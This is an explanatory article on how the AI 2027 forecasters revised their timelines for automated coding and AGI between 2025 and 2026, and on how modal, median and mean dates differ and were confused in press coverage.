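# Revising AI Timeline Forecasts: When a Later Date Is an Update and When It Moves the Goalposts

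## The AI 2027 forecast and how its dates have moved

AI timelines forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a company that builds AI. Forecasters usually publish these estimates as dates, and often change the dates later. Critics then say the forecaster has moved the goalposts by replacing a prediction that was on course to fail with one that has more time to run. The forecaster usually answers that new evidence or better analysis came along, and that keeping the old date would have been the real mistake. Either side can be right about a given revision. To judge which, one needs to know what the forecaster originally predicted and why they changed the date.

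*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually well-documented case of a forecast whose dates have moved. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own coding, then its research, and has AI far beyond human ability before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first-named author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, who did much of the quantitative forecasting behind the scenario, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

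Over the rest of 2025 both men gave later dates. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, which are different kinds of date. By November 2026 the group again expected the decisive step in 2027.

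A *milestone* is the defined capability whose arrival someone is forecasting. The *arrival distribution* is the set of probabilities the forecaster assigns to each possible arrival date and to the milestone never arriving. Because a distribution is hard to remember, people refer to a forecast by a single *headline date*, which may be its most likely year, its median (the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not) or the year on the cover. *Model output* is what a quantitative model produces before anyone adjusts it. The *all-things-considered forecast* is what the forecaster actually believes after allowing for whatever the model leaves out. *Updating* means changing the probabilities in response to evidence or better analysis while keeping the claim the same. *Moving the goalposts* means changing the claim, or what would count against it, so that a failed test no longer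 does.

### What the authors forecast in April 2025

The AI 2027 story drew on a numerical forecast. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a *superhuman coder* (SC) in-house. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must do the coding tasks of AI research at thirty times the speed of the company's best engineer.

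They estimated the date in two ways. The simpler method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public model managed tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and the two forecasters estimated that this figure doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that horizon from 15 minutes requires a little over sixteen doublings, which would take about six years at a steady pace.

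But Lifland thought a "superexponential" pace, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, was at least as likely as a steady one. At that pace, the same sixteen doublings take about three years. The model then adds some months to make the system cheap and fast enough, and shortens the total because AI is expected to speed up AI research. Since nobody knows the inputs, the forecasters drew most of them at random from wide ranges and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of results.

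The second method starts from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with objective scores. It then adds an estimate of the time AI would need to close each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work, such as learning to handle huge codebases, work without ready-made tests, and manage several projects at once.

With Lifland's inputs, the first method gave a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder and the second gave 2028. His own estimate at publication was 2030, two to three years later than his models', and he thought a superhuman coder in 2027 less likely than not. Nikola Jurkovic's estimate was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033. Kokotajlo's was closer to 2027. Scott Alexander, who wrote up the scenario, said in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's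 median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year.

### The medians up to January 2026

The group later reconstructed both men's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. The group itself defines AGI more strictly, as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

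| When stated | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | not recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not recorded |
| November 2020 | 2030 | not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | no new figure |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | no new figure |
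| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 and 2050 are back-calculations from the 30% and then 40% probability he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his figure for November 2020 concerned a "point of no return" rather than AGI as such. Even so, the table shows larger revisions before 2025 than during it. Kokotajlo moved his date by twenty years in the course of 2020, and Lifland moved his by twelve years between July 2022 and January 2024. Lifland attributes his earlier shift in 2022 to having badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the twelve-year move, but says that GPT-4 and generally faster progress than expected probably contributed.

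The reasons for the moves since the start of 2025 are easier to trace, and they differ in kind. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuaded him. He added that it probably persuaded him because a recent slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, had already shaped his intuitions. In April, Lifland moved his forecast a year earlier, to 2031, because the new forecasting models gave earlier dates than he had expected. He did not fully adopt their dates because he wanted to leave room for mistakes and missing factors.

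The first clear lengthening came in summer. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, citing corrections to the timelines model and "downlift", the finding that AI tools could slow programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 as a judgement call, after discussing the question with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, and largely coming to agree with him. In November, Kokotajlo explained his forecast of "around 2030" by saying that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland's forecast of 2035, given the same month, came from the first results of a model the group was rebuilding.

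### titotal's critique and the corrected errors

Outside criticism contributed to the corrections. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a very long critique of the timelines model. He objected more to how the model was built than to its conclusion, and mainly criticized its superexponential curve.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

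4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

Counted from March 2025, the horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever horizon the AI starts with and whatever horizon the superhuman coder needs. Even an AI that could manage only a millisecond of human work in March 2025 would pass any threshold by then. titotal thought the arguments for this curve were thin, and showed that several quite different curves fit the METR data about as well but gave dates years apart. When run backwards, the model also implied implausible research speeds for the recent past and matched the observed time horizons badly.

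The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), published in December, is the project's fullest answer. It concedes that one of the project's arguments for the superexponential curve was wrong and the rest were underdeveloped, and that the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model were badly joined. It also welcomes the point that many curves fit the data. But it still defends the superexponential curve, and says the project should have given it more weight than the original 45%. It argues that METR defines time horizon relative to people, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a trend can reach infinity in a finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially.

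That is a decent argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually. It is a much weaker argument that the bend begins at tasks of minutes or hours, or that each doubling is 10% quicker than the last rather than 3%, and the forecast date depends heavily on both. The disagreement also depends partly on how time horizon is defined. Someone who takes it to measure a task's inherent difficulty, for instance by the number of steps involved, has no reason to expect an infinite horizon.

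One revision fixed a coding error. The model estimated how much AI would be speeding up research at each point on the way to the superhuman coder by interpolating between the speed-up at the start and the speed-up at the end. With a start of 1.1 times normal speed and an end of 8.5, the intended value halfway along was about 1.9, but the code produced about 3.1 because it left out a step (subtracting 1 before interpolating and adding it back afterwards). This greatly overstated how much partly developed AI would help, so fixing it moved the median about nine months later. The fix also made the model behave much better when run backwards.

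The authors paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, including a few of the authors' own, the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Titotal was right that the model was not a firm basis for a date, since its median moved by more than two years when outsiders checked it. Yet 30% is still a large probability for something so consequential, and AI 2027 had only ever argued that 2027 was a serious possibility. The corrected median was also close to 2030, which Lifland had believed all along. He habitually discounted his own model for unknown mistakes, which in effect allowed for the bug before anyone found it.

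titotal and the authors also disagreed more generally about whether to use such models at all. titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or testing behind it, and that plans should hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors replied that decisions depend on a date anyway. They argued that someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on how long the legal profession will last in its present form, and that refusing to name a probability amounts to assuming that AGI is far off. They preferred a flawed model plus judgement to judgement alone. This seems right, but it is a better defence of having a model than of publishing a graph with a peak in 2027 to an audience that will not read the appendix.

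### The rebuilt model of December 2025

At the end of the year, the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still starts from METR's trend but models the automation of AI research in stages. It first estimates when the *Automated Coder* (AC) arrives, which is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next stage adds "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. When AI matches the best human researcher at this too, the company has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) and can fully automate its research. The model then projects how AI improves itself, towards TED-AI and beyond. Progress at each stage depends on the supply of computing power and labour, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

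With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the old time-horizon model had predicted January 2027. The group broke down the five-year difference by cause.

| What changed | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years later |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | About 1 year later |
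| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | About 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments added as a separate constraint | About 1 year later |

Very little of this shift came from disappointing news about AI. New input estimates account for a year of it, of which 0.6 came from horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The largest part of the shift reflects both an error and a change of mind. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress would run at double speed forever. The group had not realised it was assuming this. This part also includes the interpolation error. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. A reader who saw only the word "delay" in a headline would naturally have concluded that AI itself had slowed down by several years.

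Both men adjusted the model's output. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He set his own median at mid-2032 because he still expected unknown mistakes to make the model's date too early, and because he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. By late January he had moved his median to early 2032. For TED-AI, he chose an earlier date than the model's because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

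The model's forecast conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, keeping its median but widening the spread on both sides. That left about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He wrote that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue quadrupled again in 2026. At the time, he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

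### Grading the scenario against events

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) tried another way of getting a date, by checking how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. It estimated a pace multiplier for each of the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had companies reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so a rise that should have taken about two months took about six.

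They then combined the multipliers by category of prediction. Different ways of averaging gave between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The components varied a good deal:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%.
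- METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which events go as fast as in the scenario. Against the curve that the authors had originally published, which contained an error, the figure was 0.66.

In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

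The grade is less certain than a single percentage suggests. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered these worse indicators, but the choice of method matters as much as a good deal of the later evidence did. They also graded their own predictions, which is most obvious with the qualitative ones, the majority of which they judged to be on pace.

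In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in, and in August they widened it to 70–90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they combined them. By then they had dropped some older items from the list, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, with their bad miss on SWE-bench. The later figure therefore covers a somewhat different set of predictions, and part of the rise may come from that. They did record misses on newer predictions. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened, and their largest error was on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI.

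### Back to 2027

The first move towards earlier dates came on 2 April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

This revision was based mostly on new data. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, which now showed a steeper trend, and newly tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo's other reason was closer to an impression. He found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so capable that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.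 If time horizons double steadily every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Anthropic's revenue had also kept growing about tenfold a year. Most of this was the kind of evidence Kokotajlo had listed in December.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made smaller changes and introduced a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The problem with the time-horizon approach had always been that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update therefore also estimates the date from AI companies' revenue and from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

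The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. A METR study had measured uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff had put their own at about 4 in an internal survey. Kokotajlo's 2 is a judgement between the two.

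In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made the authors somewhat more confident, though they admitted that an unconscious wish to confirm their existing views might have influenced the inputs. Kokotajlo's median became November 2027 and Lifland's January 2030. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, gave January 2029. Lifland's central 80% range was wide, running from June 2027 to October 2070. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also settled a point that had been left unclear by making the forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

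Less than three months later, on 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecast again. All its authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at 50%. The November update also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

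The main cause was a single METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

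They worked out what this implied in several ways. First, they kept the existing model but discarded every simulated future that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well made the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two points. They also tried simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, gave July or September 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

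Most of these fall in 2027, which is fairly strong support for the new date if METR's estimate is right. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end AI's share would be only about 1.2. The authors said they had written the post quickly and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They had also not settled why their model's predictions had been so far off. This was the second time in a year that they had found a serious fault in the model, which this time had predicted progress that was too slow.

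The November post was still the group's latest forecast in early December 2026. Its only newer publication, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), estimates how far deliberate measures might delay the milestones. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run and a trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimated the next day that the pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The 14-day wait, if companies followed it throughout, would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei had also suggested an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half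 to five months.

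## Modal year, median date and mean date

The year in AI 2027's title was roughly the year its authors thought most likely. Most of the dates they have given since are medians. The most likely year and the median summarise the same probability distribution over arrival dates in different ways, and for AI forecasts they can easily differ by more than a year. Anyone who compares an old most likely year with a new median will therefore see a delay, even if the forecaster has not changed their mind.

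### The best single guess

Let F(t) be the probability that a milestone has arrived by date t. F(t) starts near zero and rises towards one, or towards a lower value if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive.

- The *modal year* is the calendar year in which F rises most, so it is the year with the highest probability of containing the arrival.
- The *median date* is the date at which F reaches 0.5.
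- The *mean date* is the average of all possible arrival dates, with each date weighted by its probability.

Which of these makes the best single guess depends on the penalty for being wrong, which statisticians call a *loss function*.

Suppose a guess wins a prize only if it names the right year. The chance of winning is the probability that the milestone arrives in the year named, so the best guess is the modal year. It doesn't matter how far off a wrong guess is. If the milestone arrives in 2028, guesses of 2029 and 2060 both win nothing.

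If the penalty is one point for every month of error, moving the guess a month later lowers the penalty by a point if the milestone arrives after the new guess, and raises it by a point if the milestone arrives before the old one. The move reduces the expected penalty as long as a later arrival is more likely than an earlier one, which stops being true at the median.

With squared error, a guess that is 12 months out costs 144 points and one that is 24 months out costs 576. If T is the arrival date, g the guess and E an average over the distribution, the expected penalty is

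E[(T − g)²] = Var(T) + (E[T] − g)².

The guess doesn't affect the variance, Var(T), so guessing the mean minimizes the total by making the other term zero. Because errors are squared, a small chance of being thirty years off can matter more than a large chance of being two years off.

The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should say in advance either how they will score it or which statistic they want. Otherwise two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different numbers, and the scoring can reward the wrong one. In public arguments about AI timelines, people usually skip this step. They ask when AGI will arrive, a forecaster gives a year, and readers decide for themselves whether it is the modal year, the median or the mean.

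None of the three penalties fits most practical decisions about AI very well, because expecting AI too late is often worse than expecting it too early. If each month of being caught unprepared is four times as bad as each month of preparing too soon, the best date to plan around is the date by which AI has a 20% chance of arriving, which is well before the median. In general, if each month unprepared is k times as bad, the best date is when F reaches 1/(1 + k).

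### Why the mode usually comes first

Arrival distributions generally have a long tail on the late side, because a milestone that has not arrived cannot arrive before today but can arrive arbitrarily late. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also lengthens that tail. Lifland and Jurkovic used the steady version of METR's trend, which put a superhuman coder about six years away. If time horizons doubled twice as fast, the wait would be three years shorter, but if they doubled half as fast, it would be six years longer.

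Someone at the AI Futures Project gave another reason in reply to a reader. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of progress will take longer. This spreads the late part of the distribution over more years. The same person added that a year of disappointing progress could therefore leave the forecasters less certain of the date than before.

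When a forecast has a long late tail, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean, though not always. A forecaster might think that current methods will either succeed within a few years or fail, in which case AGI would need new ideas that are decades away. That distribution has two peaks, and its median can fall between them, at a date when the forecaster thinks AGI is quite unlikely to arrive.

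The mean is the most fragile of the three because it depends so much on the far tail. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder has a median of January 2030 and an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. The earliest mean consistent with those figures is in late 2032. Calculating his actual mean would require knowing how he spreads the last 10% of probability over the years after 2070, and few people could say that about their own beliefs with any confidence.

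If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean date does not exist, because that outcome has no date to average. Treating it as infinitely distant makes the mean infinite, whether its probability is 10% or 0.1%. The median still exists as long as "never" has less than a 50% chance. A forecaster can give a mean that assumes the milestone will be reached, but this leaves out the outcomes a sceptic cares about most. AI forecasters seldom quote means, probably for these reasons.

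### One forecast with three dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2027 and his median was 2028. A simple curve shows how the two dates fit together. The curve only illustrates his position, and neither he nor his co-authors published it as their distribution.

Let the wait from 3 April 2025 follow a *log-normal* distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve. Set the median wait at 3.5 years and the spread, σ, at 0.7. With that spread, there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait is between half and twice the median. If t is the wait in years and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, then

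F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 3.5) / 0.7).

The three dates follow from standard formulas:

- Peak of the curve: 3.5 × e^(−0.7²) = 2.14 years, or May 2027.
- Median: 3.5 years, or October 2028.
- Mean: 3.5 × e^(0.7²/2) = 4.47 years, or September 2029.

The probability for a calendar year is F at the end of the year minus F at the start. For 2027 this is F(2.75) − F(1.75), or about 0.20.

| Year | Chance of arrival during the year | Chance of arrival by the end of the year |
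|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 15% | 16% |
| 2027 | 20% | 36% |
| 2028 | 17% | 54% |
| 2029 | 13% | 67% |
| 2030 | 9% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

The modal year is 2027, but only narrowly, and the forecaster would still bet almost two to one against arrival by the end of it. A forecaster can consistently call a year the most likely one and expect it to pass without the milestone. The planner from earlier, for whom being late is four times as bad as being early, would work to a deadline of March 2027.

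The choice of headline date makes only a small difference to accuracy. Under this curve, guessing the median gives an average error of 2.3 years, compared with 2.4 years for the mean and 2.6 years for the peak. All three errors are large because the uncertainty is large, whichever date a forecaster chooses.

A change in spread alone also moves the modal year and the mean date. If a forecaster keeps the median at October 2028 but becomes less sure in both directions, raising σ from 0.7 to 1, the modal year moves earlier, to 2026, while the mean moves later, to January 2031. A newspaper could report either shift as a change of mind about when AI will arrive, although the forecaster has only become less certain.

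### Dates that depend on how someone worked them out

Unlike the median, the modal year depends on how one divides up time. In the table above, 2027 is the most likely single year, but "later than 2030" has a higher chance, at 24%. In a survey that offered each year to 2030 and then "later", "later" would therefore be the most likely answer. If the wait is instead divided into periods that each last 10% longer than the one before, the most likely period falls around the median of October 2028.

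The modal year also moves in jumps because it is reported in whole years. With σ fixed at 0.7, the median in this example could slip from October 2028 to July 2029 while 2027 remained the most likely year. A slightly longer slip would change the modal year to 2028. If a forecaster reports only the modal year, readers can therefore miss a substantial revision and then mistake a trivial one for a delay of a full year.

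Scenarios can also give a badly wrong end date because of how they are written. Choosing the most likely next event at each step, though a natural way to write a story about the future, does not necessarily produce the most likely sequence of events overall.

A hypothetical project has five consecutive steps. Each step independently has a 60% chance of taking six months, a 20% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking two years. If a writer assumes the most likely length for every step, the project takes two and a half years, which is the fastest possible outcome and has only an 8% chance (0.6⁵). The most likely total is four and a half years, which is also the median and the mean. Scenarios built this way tend to run early because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early.

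Lifland described a related difficulty on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). If some "super crazy thing" has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month, so a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from AI 2027's publication to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thought a story written this way would be too normal, and said that AI 2027 probably should have contained more surprises.

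Leaving out surprises can bias the date in either direction. If the missing events are wars, chip shortages or failed training runs, the story reaches its milestone too early. If they are research breakthroughs, the story may get there too late or not at all.

AI 2027 did not get its date from a chain of this kind. According to AXRP, the authors tried to say what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as the timeline, whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. They then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving only a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the story's AI ends up with. So the modal-story problem is a weaker objection to the year 2027 than to the story's sequence of events. But Lifland also said they had not worked out in much detail what they were optimising for, and that for the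 timeline "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

That vagueness arose because 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024, but only his mode by publication. Changing the year would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the group kept it.

The last problem arises when a forecast comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, because there are two ways to get a central date from it. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the median of the results. The other method sets every input to its median and runs the model once. This is quicker and suits an interactive website, but the AI Futures Project notes that the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

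The five-step project shows why. Six months is both the median and the most likely length of each step, so a single run on median inputs gives two and a half years. The median of many random runs is four and a half years, because at least one step goes badly in most of them and none does in the single run. The size of the gap depends on how the model combines its inputs, and a model that only multiplied log-normal inputs together would have no gap.

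### How likely Kokotajlo thought 2027 was

When AI 2027 came out, there were several estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and at first they seem to conflict. Kokotajlo's median was in 2028, so he gave it less than 50%. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance that things would go at least that fast. The original time-horizon model gave about 55% with Lifland's inputs. In February 2024, Kokotajlo had written that the chance of AGI would reach about 50% within three years, or by early 2027.

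On a log-normal curve with σ = 0.7, a median "in 2028" can mean a probability of almost 50% by the end of 2027, if the median falls at the start of 2028, or 33%, if it falls at the end. When the AI Futures Project plotted its members' old forecasts, it treated a year given without a month as the middle of that year. A median in mid-2028 gives 41%, so about 40% is a reasonable reading of Kokotajlo's own view in April 2025.

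Alexander's 20% figure was for the team. According to the post, other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and also expected automation to go more slowly. Averaging their lower probabilities with Kokotajlo's could easily give about 20%. The figure was also a loose remark about the pace of the whole story, including superintelligence by early 2028 and a largely automated economy by about 2029, rather than a stated probability for one milestone.

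The 55% was a model output for the superhuman coder, a milestone that comes before AGI, and Lifland did not believe it without adjustment. The 2024 statement was older. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date, so his probability for 2027 must have fallen as well. The figures do not conflict once each is labeled with its person, milestone and date. But a reader in April 2025 who saw the 20% in one place and "2027" in another had no easy way of knowing this.

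### The January 2026 headlines

The AI Futures Project released its rebuilt model at the end of December 2025, and newspapers soon reported that the date of AI doom had slipped. The Guardian's report, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and that 2034 was the new horizon for superintelligence. Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went further, saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and was now going back on it.

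On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a correction on the AI Futures Project's blog. They sorted the errors into three groups:

- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of a milestone in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the new model's output on median inputs. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
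- The same four papers had implied that the date shown by default on the model's website was Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's inputs.

The 2027 and 2034 dates therefore differ in three ways. The 2027 date was a mode, reflected what the authors believed, and came from a story based on Kokotajlo's views. The 2034 date was the output of a single model run on median inputs, using numbers based on Lifland's views. Lifland had later dates than Kokotajlo in 2025 too, so switching from Kokotajlo's forecast to Lifland's at any time that year would have looked like a delay.

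The table compares the reported shifts with changes in each man's median. If one date is only a year and the other is more precise, the table uses the middle of that year, following the group's convention.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, autonomous coding | 2027 | Early 2030s | About 4 years |
| Press, superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
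| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3½ years |
| Lifland's median for automated coding | 2030 | Early 2032 | About 1½ years |

The last row compares slightly different milestones, because the group had replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, which it considers somewhat weaker. Lifland's shift would have been a little larger if the definition had stayed the same. In the comments on the group's announcement on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader praised the move "from 2027 to 2031", and one of the authors, evidently Kokotajlo, replied that his own shift on coding was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

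The newspapers were right that both men had moved their dates later by years, but they got the size of the move wrong, most of all for Kokotajlo, whom the stories named. A seven-year slip suggests that the original forecast had collapsed. A slip of two and a half years is much less dramatic, though still large for a forecast that was only about three years out. Part of the gap would exist without any revision. In the log-normal example, the peak and the median are 16 months apart on the day the forecast comes out.

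Not all of the complaints are equally fair. The Irish Examiner's version said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo as saying that their timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". A careful reader could have worked out from this that the article's main comparison was unsound. Inc.'s article can't be defended in the same way. In the scenario, humanity dies in 2030, and only in one of two endings.

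The authors also bear some of the blame. In their correction, they call it wrong to compare an old mode with a new median-input run, but concede that the matter was tricky because they had given little prominence to their old medians and new mode. A footnote to AI 2027 said that the story showed something like the authors' mode and that their median was somewhat later. But a journalist comparing the old and new forecasts would find 2027 prominently displayed for the old one and a website showing Lifland's dates for the new one. The AI Futures Project's announcement opened by saying that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. This was a proper comparison of the two models, but readers could easily mistake it for the change in the authors' beliefs, which was smaller.

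The group later switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027. It had also written to each publication's contact address. Lifland and his co-authors told a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post that they got one reply, which denied that anything in the article was wrong.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Using the mode as the central forecast has precedent. In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a *fan chart*, in which shaded bands spread out from the present to show how likely different outcomes are, and it used the mode as its central projection.

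The Bank's curve joins halves of two bell curves at a common peak, with spread σ₁ below the peak and σ₂ above it. The chance that inflation will exceed the mode is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean is above the mode by about 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁). If the spread is 1 percentage point on the low side and 1.5 on the high side, inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the central projection, and the mean is 0.4 points above the mode. The Bank could therefore publish a central number while believing that inflation would probably exceed it, just as Kokotajlo could name 2027 while thinking a later date more likely than not.

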